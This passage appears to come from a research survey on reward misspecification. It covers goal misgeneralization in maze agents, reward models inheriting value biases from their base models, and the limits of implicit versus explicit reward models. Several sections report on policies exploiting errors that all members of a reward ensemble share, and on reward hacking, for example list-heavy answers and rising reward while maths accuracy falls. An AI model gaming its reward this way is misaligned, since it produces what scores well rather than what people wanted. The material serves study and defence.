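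The regret-based methods failed in some conditions. In the key game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training. A mouse rarely achieves a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so the best return so far underestimates what is possible and makes the level seem to leave little room for improvement. The adversary therefore selected too few of the levels that would have corrected the agent. In all three games, every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low. ACCEL with exact regret failed only when there were none. ACCEL could succeed even then if its edits were allowed to create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese to a random position, but a developer who includes that edit has already decided that training will vary the cheese's position.

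### What the method needs

The approach requires access to distinguishing levels before deployment, but developers don't have to know which levels these are or what the proxy is. If no such levels are available, the agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, an option that *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explores. The agent would have to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, which may be difficult when the only change is the position of an object the network has learned to ignore.

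The approach also needs a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels. This is easy in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. It is a strong assumption for a reward learned from people, because such a reward is most likely to be wrong in rare situations. If developers measured regret with the Feeding robot's signed-distance reward, the adversary would search for situations in which the robot failed to put the spoon behind the person's head, and training would teach the robot to put it there.

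The theorem about expected return shows only that a proxy-seeking policy can be acceptable. It does not model inductive bias, so it cannot predict whether training will find that policy or a better one. In the dish experiment, the researchers encoded the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn from. When they used one channel for each, even standard training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. The game and its rewards had not changed, so the 1% threshold partly reflects a bias that the researchers had deliberately added.

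### Which policy training finds

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, propose a theory of which policy wins. They analyse an idealised Bayesian learner that trades regret against complexity. A policy counts as simple if many nearby settings of the network's weights perform almost equally well. The learner switches from a simple policy to a more complex and better one after about n episodes, where

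n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

Suppose going to the cheese is 20 units more complex than going to the corner. If the average regret from ignoring the cheese is 0.01 per episode, the learner switches to the cheese after about 19,800 episodes. If levels that distinguish the two behaviors are ten times as common, the regret is 0.1 and it switches after about 1,460. If no levels distinguish them, the regret is zero and it never switches. This resembles the compression account of simplicity bias in the robot tasks, with regret in place of prediction errors.

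Elliott and colleagues then trained a network on a version of the cheese game without internal walls. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Estimated complexity rose sharply at each transition, as the theory predicts. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and placed randomly in the rest. The mouse still went through a corner-seeking phase, even though levels that distinguished the cheese from the corner were common. Nobody has proved how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner.

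A network's preference can also depend on details that seem irrelevant to the task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. When the researchers offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. Some agents had probably learned to find the goal through the green channel and others through the red. A test of one agent may therefore not predict how another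 will behave, even if both were trained the same way.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found more regularity across 298 maze agents. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and objects rewarded early in training stayed attractive after training on a new goal. Brown and Young's model gives each feature a value and raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. More salient features gain value faster.

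For example, suppose the target total is 1 and shape has four times the learning rate of colour. Training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 0.8 and red a value of 0.2. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the shape already supplies 0.8, so only 0.2 remains. Black gets a fifth of this, or 0.04, and red keeps its 0.2. The agent will now tend to prefer a red diamond to a black one, even though it was trained most recently on a black cross.

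When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. However, a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, and all the agents used the same kind of network.

### Giving the learner a better hint

Developers can try to shift the bias towards the intended goal by giving the policy a description of its task in words, an approach Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention as complementary to theirs. The words help only if training gives them a distinct meaning. If the instruction "get the coin" always comes with a coin at the far right, the agent can learn that it means "go right". Training on other tasks, with coins in other places, could separate the two meanings.

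*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) draws on a language model's pretraining for advice about what to vary. The prompts describe the maze and state that the mouse should get the cheese, and the model's analysis includes the risk that the policy could learn to navigate to a fixed cheese location.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal when it kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had moved. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one the designer wanted, so the algorithm still needs an assumption to choose between them.

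### Whether these agents have goals

Saying that the mouse "wants" the corner may attribute too much to it. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals through behaviour. A policy has a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it desires or internally represents that goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy also has the capabilities that the intended task requires.

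Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares how well a goal-seeking agent and a fixed set of reactions explain the behaviour. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

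Even a policy that passes this test may not have one clear goal. The CoinRun agent could have been heading right or towards the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. But the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a mouse trained with the cheese near the top right corner. The mouse went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, so the paper describes the network as pursuing multiple goals.

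*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends the concept of internally represented goals, including those a network represents only implicitly. It argues that the distinction between goals and capabilities matters in practice, because an agent that plans with a biased reward model will pursue the wrong goal more competently as its predictions about the world improve.

Brown and Young provide some evidence that such agents have stable preferences. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a new pair the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of pairs, although training had not required the agents to choose consistently.

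## Reward models that keep the values of the language model they are built on

The maze agents started training from random weights, and chance differences between runs could change which feature an agent followed. A reward model for language usually starts from a pretrained language model, its base model. The comparisons used to turn it into a reward model don't fully determine how it scores responses, and what the base model learned earlier helps determine the rest.

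### Equal accuracy, different choices

Even the random seed used in pretraining can affect a reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the seed, which set their starting weights and the sample they saw from a shared body of text. The researchers then trained each copy five times per task, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were to score summaries of Reddit posts, the helpfulness of an assistant's answers, and the factual consistency of summaries with their sources.

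The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations of less than one percentage point. But when picking the best of 16 new responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

Models from the same pretraining run also tended to make the same mistakes. They gave high scores to each other's top choices, while models from other runs scored those choices significantly lower. Reinforcement learning made the disagreements worse, especially when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was weak. As with the Feeding robot, a test on familiar data could not show how the reward models would score the outputs that optimisation produced.

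### What averaging can remove

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make those mistakes harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores using the mean, the median and other methods. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward, so the models' scores might not share a zero point. The researchers therefore added a small training penalty that pushed the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

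They used the ensembles to choose among summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated the results with a larger reward model. With an ensemble from five pretraining runs, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for the average individual model.

The ensembles did not stop policies from exploiting errors that all their members shared. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons contained lists, and lists were about as common in rejected answers as in preferred ones. The researchers suggest that optimisation moves the policy far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

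Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of J evaluators has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Five evaluators with independent errors reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ². Even a hundred such evaluators reduce it to about 0.505σ², slightly more than the 0.5σ² that two independent evaluators would give.

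Measuring how much the members disagree does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose every member scores answers with lists one point higher than otherwise similar answers. The answers with lists may really be one point better, or every member may overrate them by one point. The scores are the same in both cases, so Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying a shared error requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

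In some ensembles, the reward models share nearly all their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward models built on the same frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which differ only in about 2,000 final weights each. Such an ensemble takes little compute, but all its members score an answer using the same extracted features. Using unrelated base models doesn't fully solve this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of language models from four families, without training them as reward models. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

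### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The T5 experiment shows that pretraining affects a reward model's choices, but it doesn't show whether pretraining gives the model recognisable values. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Google's Gemma models. This exhaustive token search is certain to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling could miss.

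Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma ranked forms of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, pairs with the same base model tended to rank tokens more similarly. However, most of this effect overlapped with the models' positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, so the base model's own contribution was hard to isolate.

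Many reward models in the search also gave higher scores to common words, even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative the words were. Five of the ten models did this for the "greatest thing" question. How often a word appears in English should have little to do with whether it is a good answer. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict common words, so the researchers suspect that some of this tendency carries over into the reward.

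### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically, using ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. They expanded the question into 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, with variations such as "in the world" or "of all time".

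To measure values, the researchers used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other groups words by five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each reward model and prompt, they calculated the median rank of the words in each category.

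When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that each family gives certain words higher scores whatever the question.

The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. This is a moderate difference in emphasis rather than a sign of opposing values. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, by an average of 5 to 0 in Gemma-based models and 3.7 to 2.3 in Llama-based models.

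The results for the five moral themes were less consistent. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions, so it is doubtful that those scores reflect a value.

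Model size could also have affected the comparison, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The developers also used different data and training methods. To isolate the base model's influence, Christian and colleagues looked at the base models directly and then trained their own reward models.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

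If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already be present in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues gave the same 54 prompts to a small Gemma model and a small Llama model and recorded the probability each assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, and the pattern again reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. It appeared in both the pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions, so instruction training cannot be its only source.

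They also compared the two models across their whole shared vocabulary, using the formula for the best policy in RLHF. That policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/τ). We can run the calculation backwards and find the reward that would turn one language model, with probability p for an answer, into another, with probability q:

r = τ × (log q − log p) + a constant.

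In practice, tokens that neither model would produce dominate this measure. A fragment of code with a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other has a log ratio of 6.9. A word that rises from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of only 1.4, although the second change matters far more. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the code fragment's score to almost zero and gives the word a score of 0.35.

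"Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens when Gemma was the starting point and Llama was the target. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the calculation for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be specific to small models or to one training run, although these comparisons used only the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

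### Training on identical data

For the controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama (3 billion) on the same comparisons, with the same settings and the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They ran the token search after every 1,000 steps.

In the run with about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first few thousand steps and stabilised about a third of the way through training, but it never closed. The comparisons pulled the models towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model did the reverse, raising its scores for words such as "families" and lowering them for words such as "decision".

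The researchers then varied the amount of data, using subsets of another dataset, and added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. For comparison, they examined reward models that Rui Yang and colleagues had trained on a much larger dataset.

| Base models | Comparisons used in training | Difference in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present, though more data helped |
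| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly offset |
| Qwen and the other two | Up to 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by Yang and colleagues | More than 630,000 | Large |

The Qwen-based model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. In the Skywork run, its distance from the others did not shrink and may have grown.

The last row of the table shows that training on a large dataset does not guarantee that a reward model will lose its base model's values. The training method may matter as much as the number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values, so the row is not evidence that 630,000 comparisons have less effect than 106,000.

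### Pretraining as a prior over values

The base model acts somewhat like a prior in Bayesian statistics. Most comparisons in a preference dataset concern things like whether code works or an explanation is clear. They contain almost no evidence about whether people value love more than freedom, so how the reward model ranks the two depends largely on the base model.

A rough calculation shows why so much data may be necessary. Suppose one learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that people put communion above agency, and another starts with odds of 1 to 9. The result of comparing two pasta recipes is equally probable either way, so it changes neither learner's odds. Suppose that one comparison in 10,000 is relevant, and that its result is 1.5 times as probable if people put communion first. After 13,000 comparisons, the learners have probably seen only one relevant example, which moves their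 odds to 13.5 to 1 and 1 to 6. After 100,000, they have seen about ten, which multiply the starting odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Both learners now favour communion, with odds of roughly 500 to 1 and 6 to 1.

More of the same data would eventually remove the disagreement in this calculation, but it would take far more than the few hundred comparisons about values that would also remove it.

Real training differs from this in at least two ways. A Bayesian learner's odds would have kept moving until the end of the Skywork run, whereas the reward models' rankings settled early. The base model also affects how a network generalises from each comparison. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that, if the base model's features stay fixed, training on a comparison changes an ordinary reward model's score for another answer only through those features. If one base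 model represents "love" much like a warm, encouraging answer, a comparison that favours such an answer will also raise the score of "love". With another base model, the same comparison might raise the score of "freedom" more. This could explain why identical data did not bring Qwen closer to the others.

None of these experiments shows which ranking is right. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models learned from the same people's judgments, so when they rank two words in opposite orders, at most one can match those people's average view. The researchers did not ask those people how they would rank love and freedom.

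### Related results in language models

A reward model matters mainly for its effect on the policy, which has its own pretraining. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models after preference training. They gave the models situations such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star out of five, with a choice of replies ranging from blunt to kind. From each model's choices, they estimated how much weight it put on being informative, on being kind and on how the speaker comes across.

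The experiments covered all eight combinations of two base models (Qwen and Llama, with 7 to 8 billion parameters), two feedback datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The datasets had sensible effects. For example, the one that stressed harmlessness led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen generally stayed more focused on information than Llama, and the choice of base model appeared to matter more than the dataset or method. On one measure, however, all the models trained with reinforcement learning converged on a similar balance between appearing informative and appearing kind.

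A model can keep its starting values even when the training data address them directly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers. They then trained the copies on an even mixture with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from comparisons without a separate reward model. The copies stayed close to the positions they held before DPO. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture did remove the partisan lean.

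The formula for the best policy predicts this result for DPO. If the comparisons favour two answers equally often, their rewards are equal, so the policy keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities between them, even if that model favoured one of them.

When developers build the policy and the reward model from the same base model, the tendencies that both inherit can compound. Suppose the base model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and the reward model, because it inherited the same tendency, gives "love" a reward 0.5 higher. With a drift penalty of strength τ = 0.5, training multiplies the ratio by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, so the policy becomes about 5.4 times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom". A stronger drift penalty would reduce this multiplier but not the original two-to-one ratio.

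### How far the results reach

The strongest evidence about inherited values comes from one-word answers, which are rare in real use. Christian and colleagues' earlier paper also searched for high-scoring multi-token answers and found similar patterns, but those answers were artificial strings optimised by an algorithm. Nobody has yet shown that a Llama-based reward model would, for example, prefer a full page of career advice that puts independence ahead of family. The 54 prompts are also close paraphrases of two questions, so they test sensitivity to wording more than they test a range of moral situations.

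The controlled runs used only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and measured only agency and communion. They also used low-rank adaptation, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and limits how the base model's weights can change. Full training might overcome the inherited difference with less data, or larger models might need more. The estimate of 100,000 comparisons therefore applies only to one pair of small models.

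Larger models provide some independent evidence that the base model influences the reward model, though not for these particular values. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained 120 reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, built from several base models and using two collections of preferences. When reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, they tended to rank answers from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they had trained on. A direct replication on newer models should be feasible, since the Skywork-V2 reward models share a training pipeline but have different base models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) already uses three of them to study how other biases vary with the base model.

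### When the prior helps

A reward model with no prior from pretraining would be far worse, because it would have to learn what words mean from the comparisons alone. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) says that developers start from language models because of their semantic knowledge. Specific skills carry over too. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the best reward model based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, a family known for its mathematical ability, scored 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 69.9% for the best one based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

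Pretraining may also supply some of the assumptions that behaviour cannot provide. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner needs normative assumptions to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Human writing is full of such judgments, for example that someone who forgot their umbrella did not want to get wet. A base model that has absorbed them is more likely to interpret a comparison sensibly than a learner that prefers the shortest explanation. We think this is an advantage, but training on human text doesn't determine a single prior. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned from huge collections of it and still differ, and their developers did not choose those differences by asking the people who would use the models.

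Developers can choose a base model partly for its values, as Christian and colleagues recommend, but the policy's starting model also limits the choice. *RewardBench 2* used 17 of its reward models for reinforcement learning and found that those built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve it, even if they had high benchmark scores. Developers therefore have a practical reason to use related models for the reward model and the policy, although doing so can compound an inherited bias.

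As a compromise, developers could train a second reward model on an unrelated base model and use it only as a check. Where the two models rank answers differently, developers could ask people for more comparisons. This would not reveal biases that both models share. In the first token search, for example, both the model that ranked "love" first and the one that ranked "freedom" first gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect this came from the preference data, where such words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected answers.

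## Two ways to read a reward from the same language model

Two reward models can start from the same language model, learn from the same comparisons with the same loss, and still rank new answers differently because their developers turn the network's output into a number in different ways. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Noam Razin, Yong Lin, Jiarui Yao and Sanjeev Arora isolate the effect of this choice.

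### Two formulas

An explicit reward model is the standard kind, in which a small added component computes the score. For a prompt x and an answer y,

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩.

Here h(x, y) is the hidden representation, the network's list of features for the prompt and answer, and u is the component's list of weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

An implicit reward model has no added component. Its reward comes from π(y | x), the probability that the language model gives to the whole answer:

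r(x, y) = τ ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The reference model π_ref is normally a copy of the language model made before it was trained on the comparisons. If training doubles an answer's probability, the answer's reward is τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ. If the probability stays the same, the reward is zero.

This formula is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like the reward that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma with Llama, it comes from rearranging the formula for the best RLHF policy to solve for the reward. This leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, but the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore put the log ratios into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The log ratio can also score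 answers from other sources, for example to label new comparisons.

An implicit reward model can in theory approximate an explicit one, but *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that implicit models were worse than explicit ones at ranking unfamiliar answers.

### What one training step changes

To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues calculate how one training step on a comparison changes the reward of another answer. They hold the hidden representations fixed, so only the final layer changes.

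Let y⁺ be the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. In an explicit model, the step moves the weights u in the direction h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). The reward of another answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ then changes by

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = ηg⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩,

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. The other answer gains reward if its representation is more similar to that of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one, whatever words it contains. Suppose the preferred answer "yes" has the representation (1, 0), the rejected answer "no" has (−1, 0), and "certainly" has (0.9, 0.3) because it means nearly the same as "yes". With ηg = 0.05, "certainly" gains 0.05 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.09.

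An implicit model has a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. It combines each list with the representation of the text so far to score each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. When the answers are single tokens, a training step on the same comparison raises the score of "yes", lowers the score of "no" and leaves all other scores unchanged.

The other probabilities still change, because the total must remain one. Suppose the model gives "yes" 50%, "no" 30%, and "certainly" and "nope" 10% each. If the step raises the score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1, "yes" rises to 54.0% and "no" falls to 26.5%. "Certainly" and "nope" both fall to 9.8%, so "certainly" loses exactly as much reward as "nope", even though it agrees with the preferred answer.

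For longer answers, the calculation pairs every position k in the new answer with every position l in a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity between the representations of the text before those positions, multiplied by

ρ = m − p − q + s.

The term m is 1 if both positions hold the same token and 0 otherwise. The probability the model gives the new answer's token at the training position is p, and the probability it gives the training answer's token at the new position is q. The overlap s is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the product of each token's probabilities at the two positions. The change in reward is ηgτ² × (total for the preferred answer − total for the rejected answer).

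Matching tokens never give a negative ρ, but different tokens can, especially if each was likely at the other's position. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% and "certainly" 30%, and spreads the rest over many other tokens, so that s is about 0.34. Pairing "yes" with "yes" gives ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.34. Pairing "certainly" with "yes" gives 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.46. Synonyms are often likely at each other's positions, so a paraphrase of a preferred answer can lose reward.

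The implicit formula does not require this. "Yes" and "certainly" would have equal rewards if training doubled the probability of both. The comparison is consistent with that outcome, but the training step does not produce it.

### Answers made of new tokens

Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem about test pairs in which neither answer appeared among the training answers. It assumes that every answer, in training and in testing, is a single token, that the representations stay fixed, and that each kind of model can fit the training comparisons perfectly. It also assumes that gradient descent uses small enough steps and that the reference model is the starting model.

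Under these conditions, both models reach 100% accuracy on the training data, but the implicit model's test accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 no matter how long training lasts or how good the representations are. Training changes the weight lists only of tokens that appear as answers, so "certainly" and "nope" keep their original scores. Converting the scores into probabilities affects both equally, so their rewards are tied, and a tie counts as half correct.

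The explicit model's accuracy depends on the base model's representations. As training continues, the direction of u approaches the one that separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin. The model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The theorem gives no guarantee if the base model represents "certainly" and "nope" badly.

Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li that, under similar conditions, implicit reward models can still generalise well to new prompts if the answers were used in training.

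### A test with paraphrases

In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used 80 training prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no", with four phrasings of each. The researchers trained reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time updating the whole network.

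The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. When paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope" replaced those phrasings, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.00, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones.

An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than the 0.5 in the theorem and means that the implicit models nearly always ranked disagreement above agreement. Shared words may have contributed. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", and so do two of the four rejected training answers, but none of the preferred ones do. A model that has learned to make "My" less probable at the start of an answer will give less reward to any answer that starts that way. The test included only two paraphrases on each side, so the exact figure may differ for other wordings.

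### Rewording, translation and new subjects

A larger experiment used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and repeated each run with three random seeds. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 preserved the meaning.

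The table shows average accuracy. It includes generative reward models, which judge an answer by answering a question about it.

| Test after training on chat | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
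| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% |

The explicit model beat the implicit one in all 18 runs on paraphrased chat, although both kinds had fitted over 99% of their training comparisons. But paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both by about the same amount, 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones, so the gap was already there on the original answers. Translation into French lowered accuracy more for the explicit models (10.7 points) than for the implicit ones (3.0). Razin and colleagues argue that differences in wording also explain the original gap, because new answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words. This is plausible, but these figures alone are not enough to establish it.

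Training on mathematics gave a clearer result. After 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored about 97% on new solutions from that dataset. On the RewardBench mathematics problems, which the researchers treat as similar content in different wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. The explicit models may still not be checking the reasoning, since correct and incorrect solutions could differ in style in both datasets.

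After training on chat, the implicit models scored 22 points higher than the explicit ones on the same RewardBench problems. They also did better on code, whether they had been trained on chat or on mathematics (74.0% against 60.4% after mathematics). Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. A developer who expects to use a reward model on new subjects therefore can't assume that the explicit kind is safer.

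Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. On the original chat answers, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Larger gaps help reinforcement learning, because a policy improves slowly when the answers it produces all have similar rewards.

### Checking an answer without being able to write it

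Some researchers had explained the gap differently. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so raising the reward it gives correct answers also makes it more likely to write them. If writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, an implicit model seems to have a harder task than an explicit model, which only has to recognise it.

Razin and colleagues prove that this argument fails. Suppose an implicit model must score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one. It can do so while its total probability of producing a correct answer is at most

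(the reference model's probability) × e^(δ/τ).

Multiplying the probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/τ) and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one produces such a model. With δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new model solves it at most about seven times in a billion, yet it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

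The researchers then tested the argument with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no one knows an efficient method for finding a valid one in general. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 networks of ten points, with a valid route as the preferred answer and an invalid route as the rejected one.

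On 200 new networks, the implicit model had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit model 0.980. When the researchers asked the implicit model for one route per network, it produced no valid routes, even for the training networks. This would be expected if it had learned little about finding routes, since a random ordering of ten points has only a 1 in 181,440 chance of matching a particular cycle. The experiment shows that an implicit model can learn to check answers without learning to write them. The difficulty of writing good answers may still affect how DPO and RLHF compare as ways to train a policy.

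Two other differences did not explain the gap. Unlike an explicit reward, an implicit reward depends on the representations of partial answers and subtracts the reference model's log probability. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers built an explicit model that averaged the representations at all positions and an implicit model without a reference, and the pattern of results stayed the same.

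### What each reward responds to

If a reward's meaning consists of the features that raise or lower it, the two readings can mean different things even when their developers call both "helpfulness". An explicit reward measures how far an answer lies along one direction in the network's representations, so it depends on the features those representations contain. An implicit reward measures how much more probable training has made the answer's exact sequence of tokens, so good content raises it only to the extent that training has made that content more probable in that wording.

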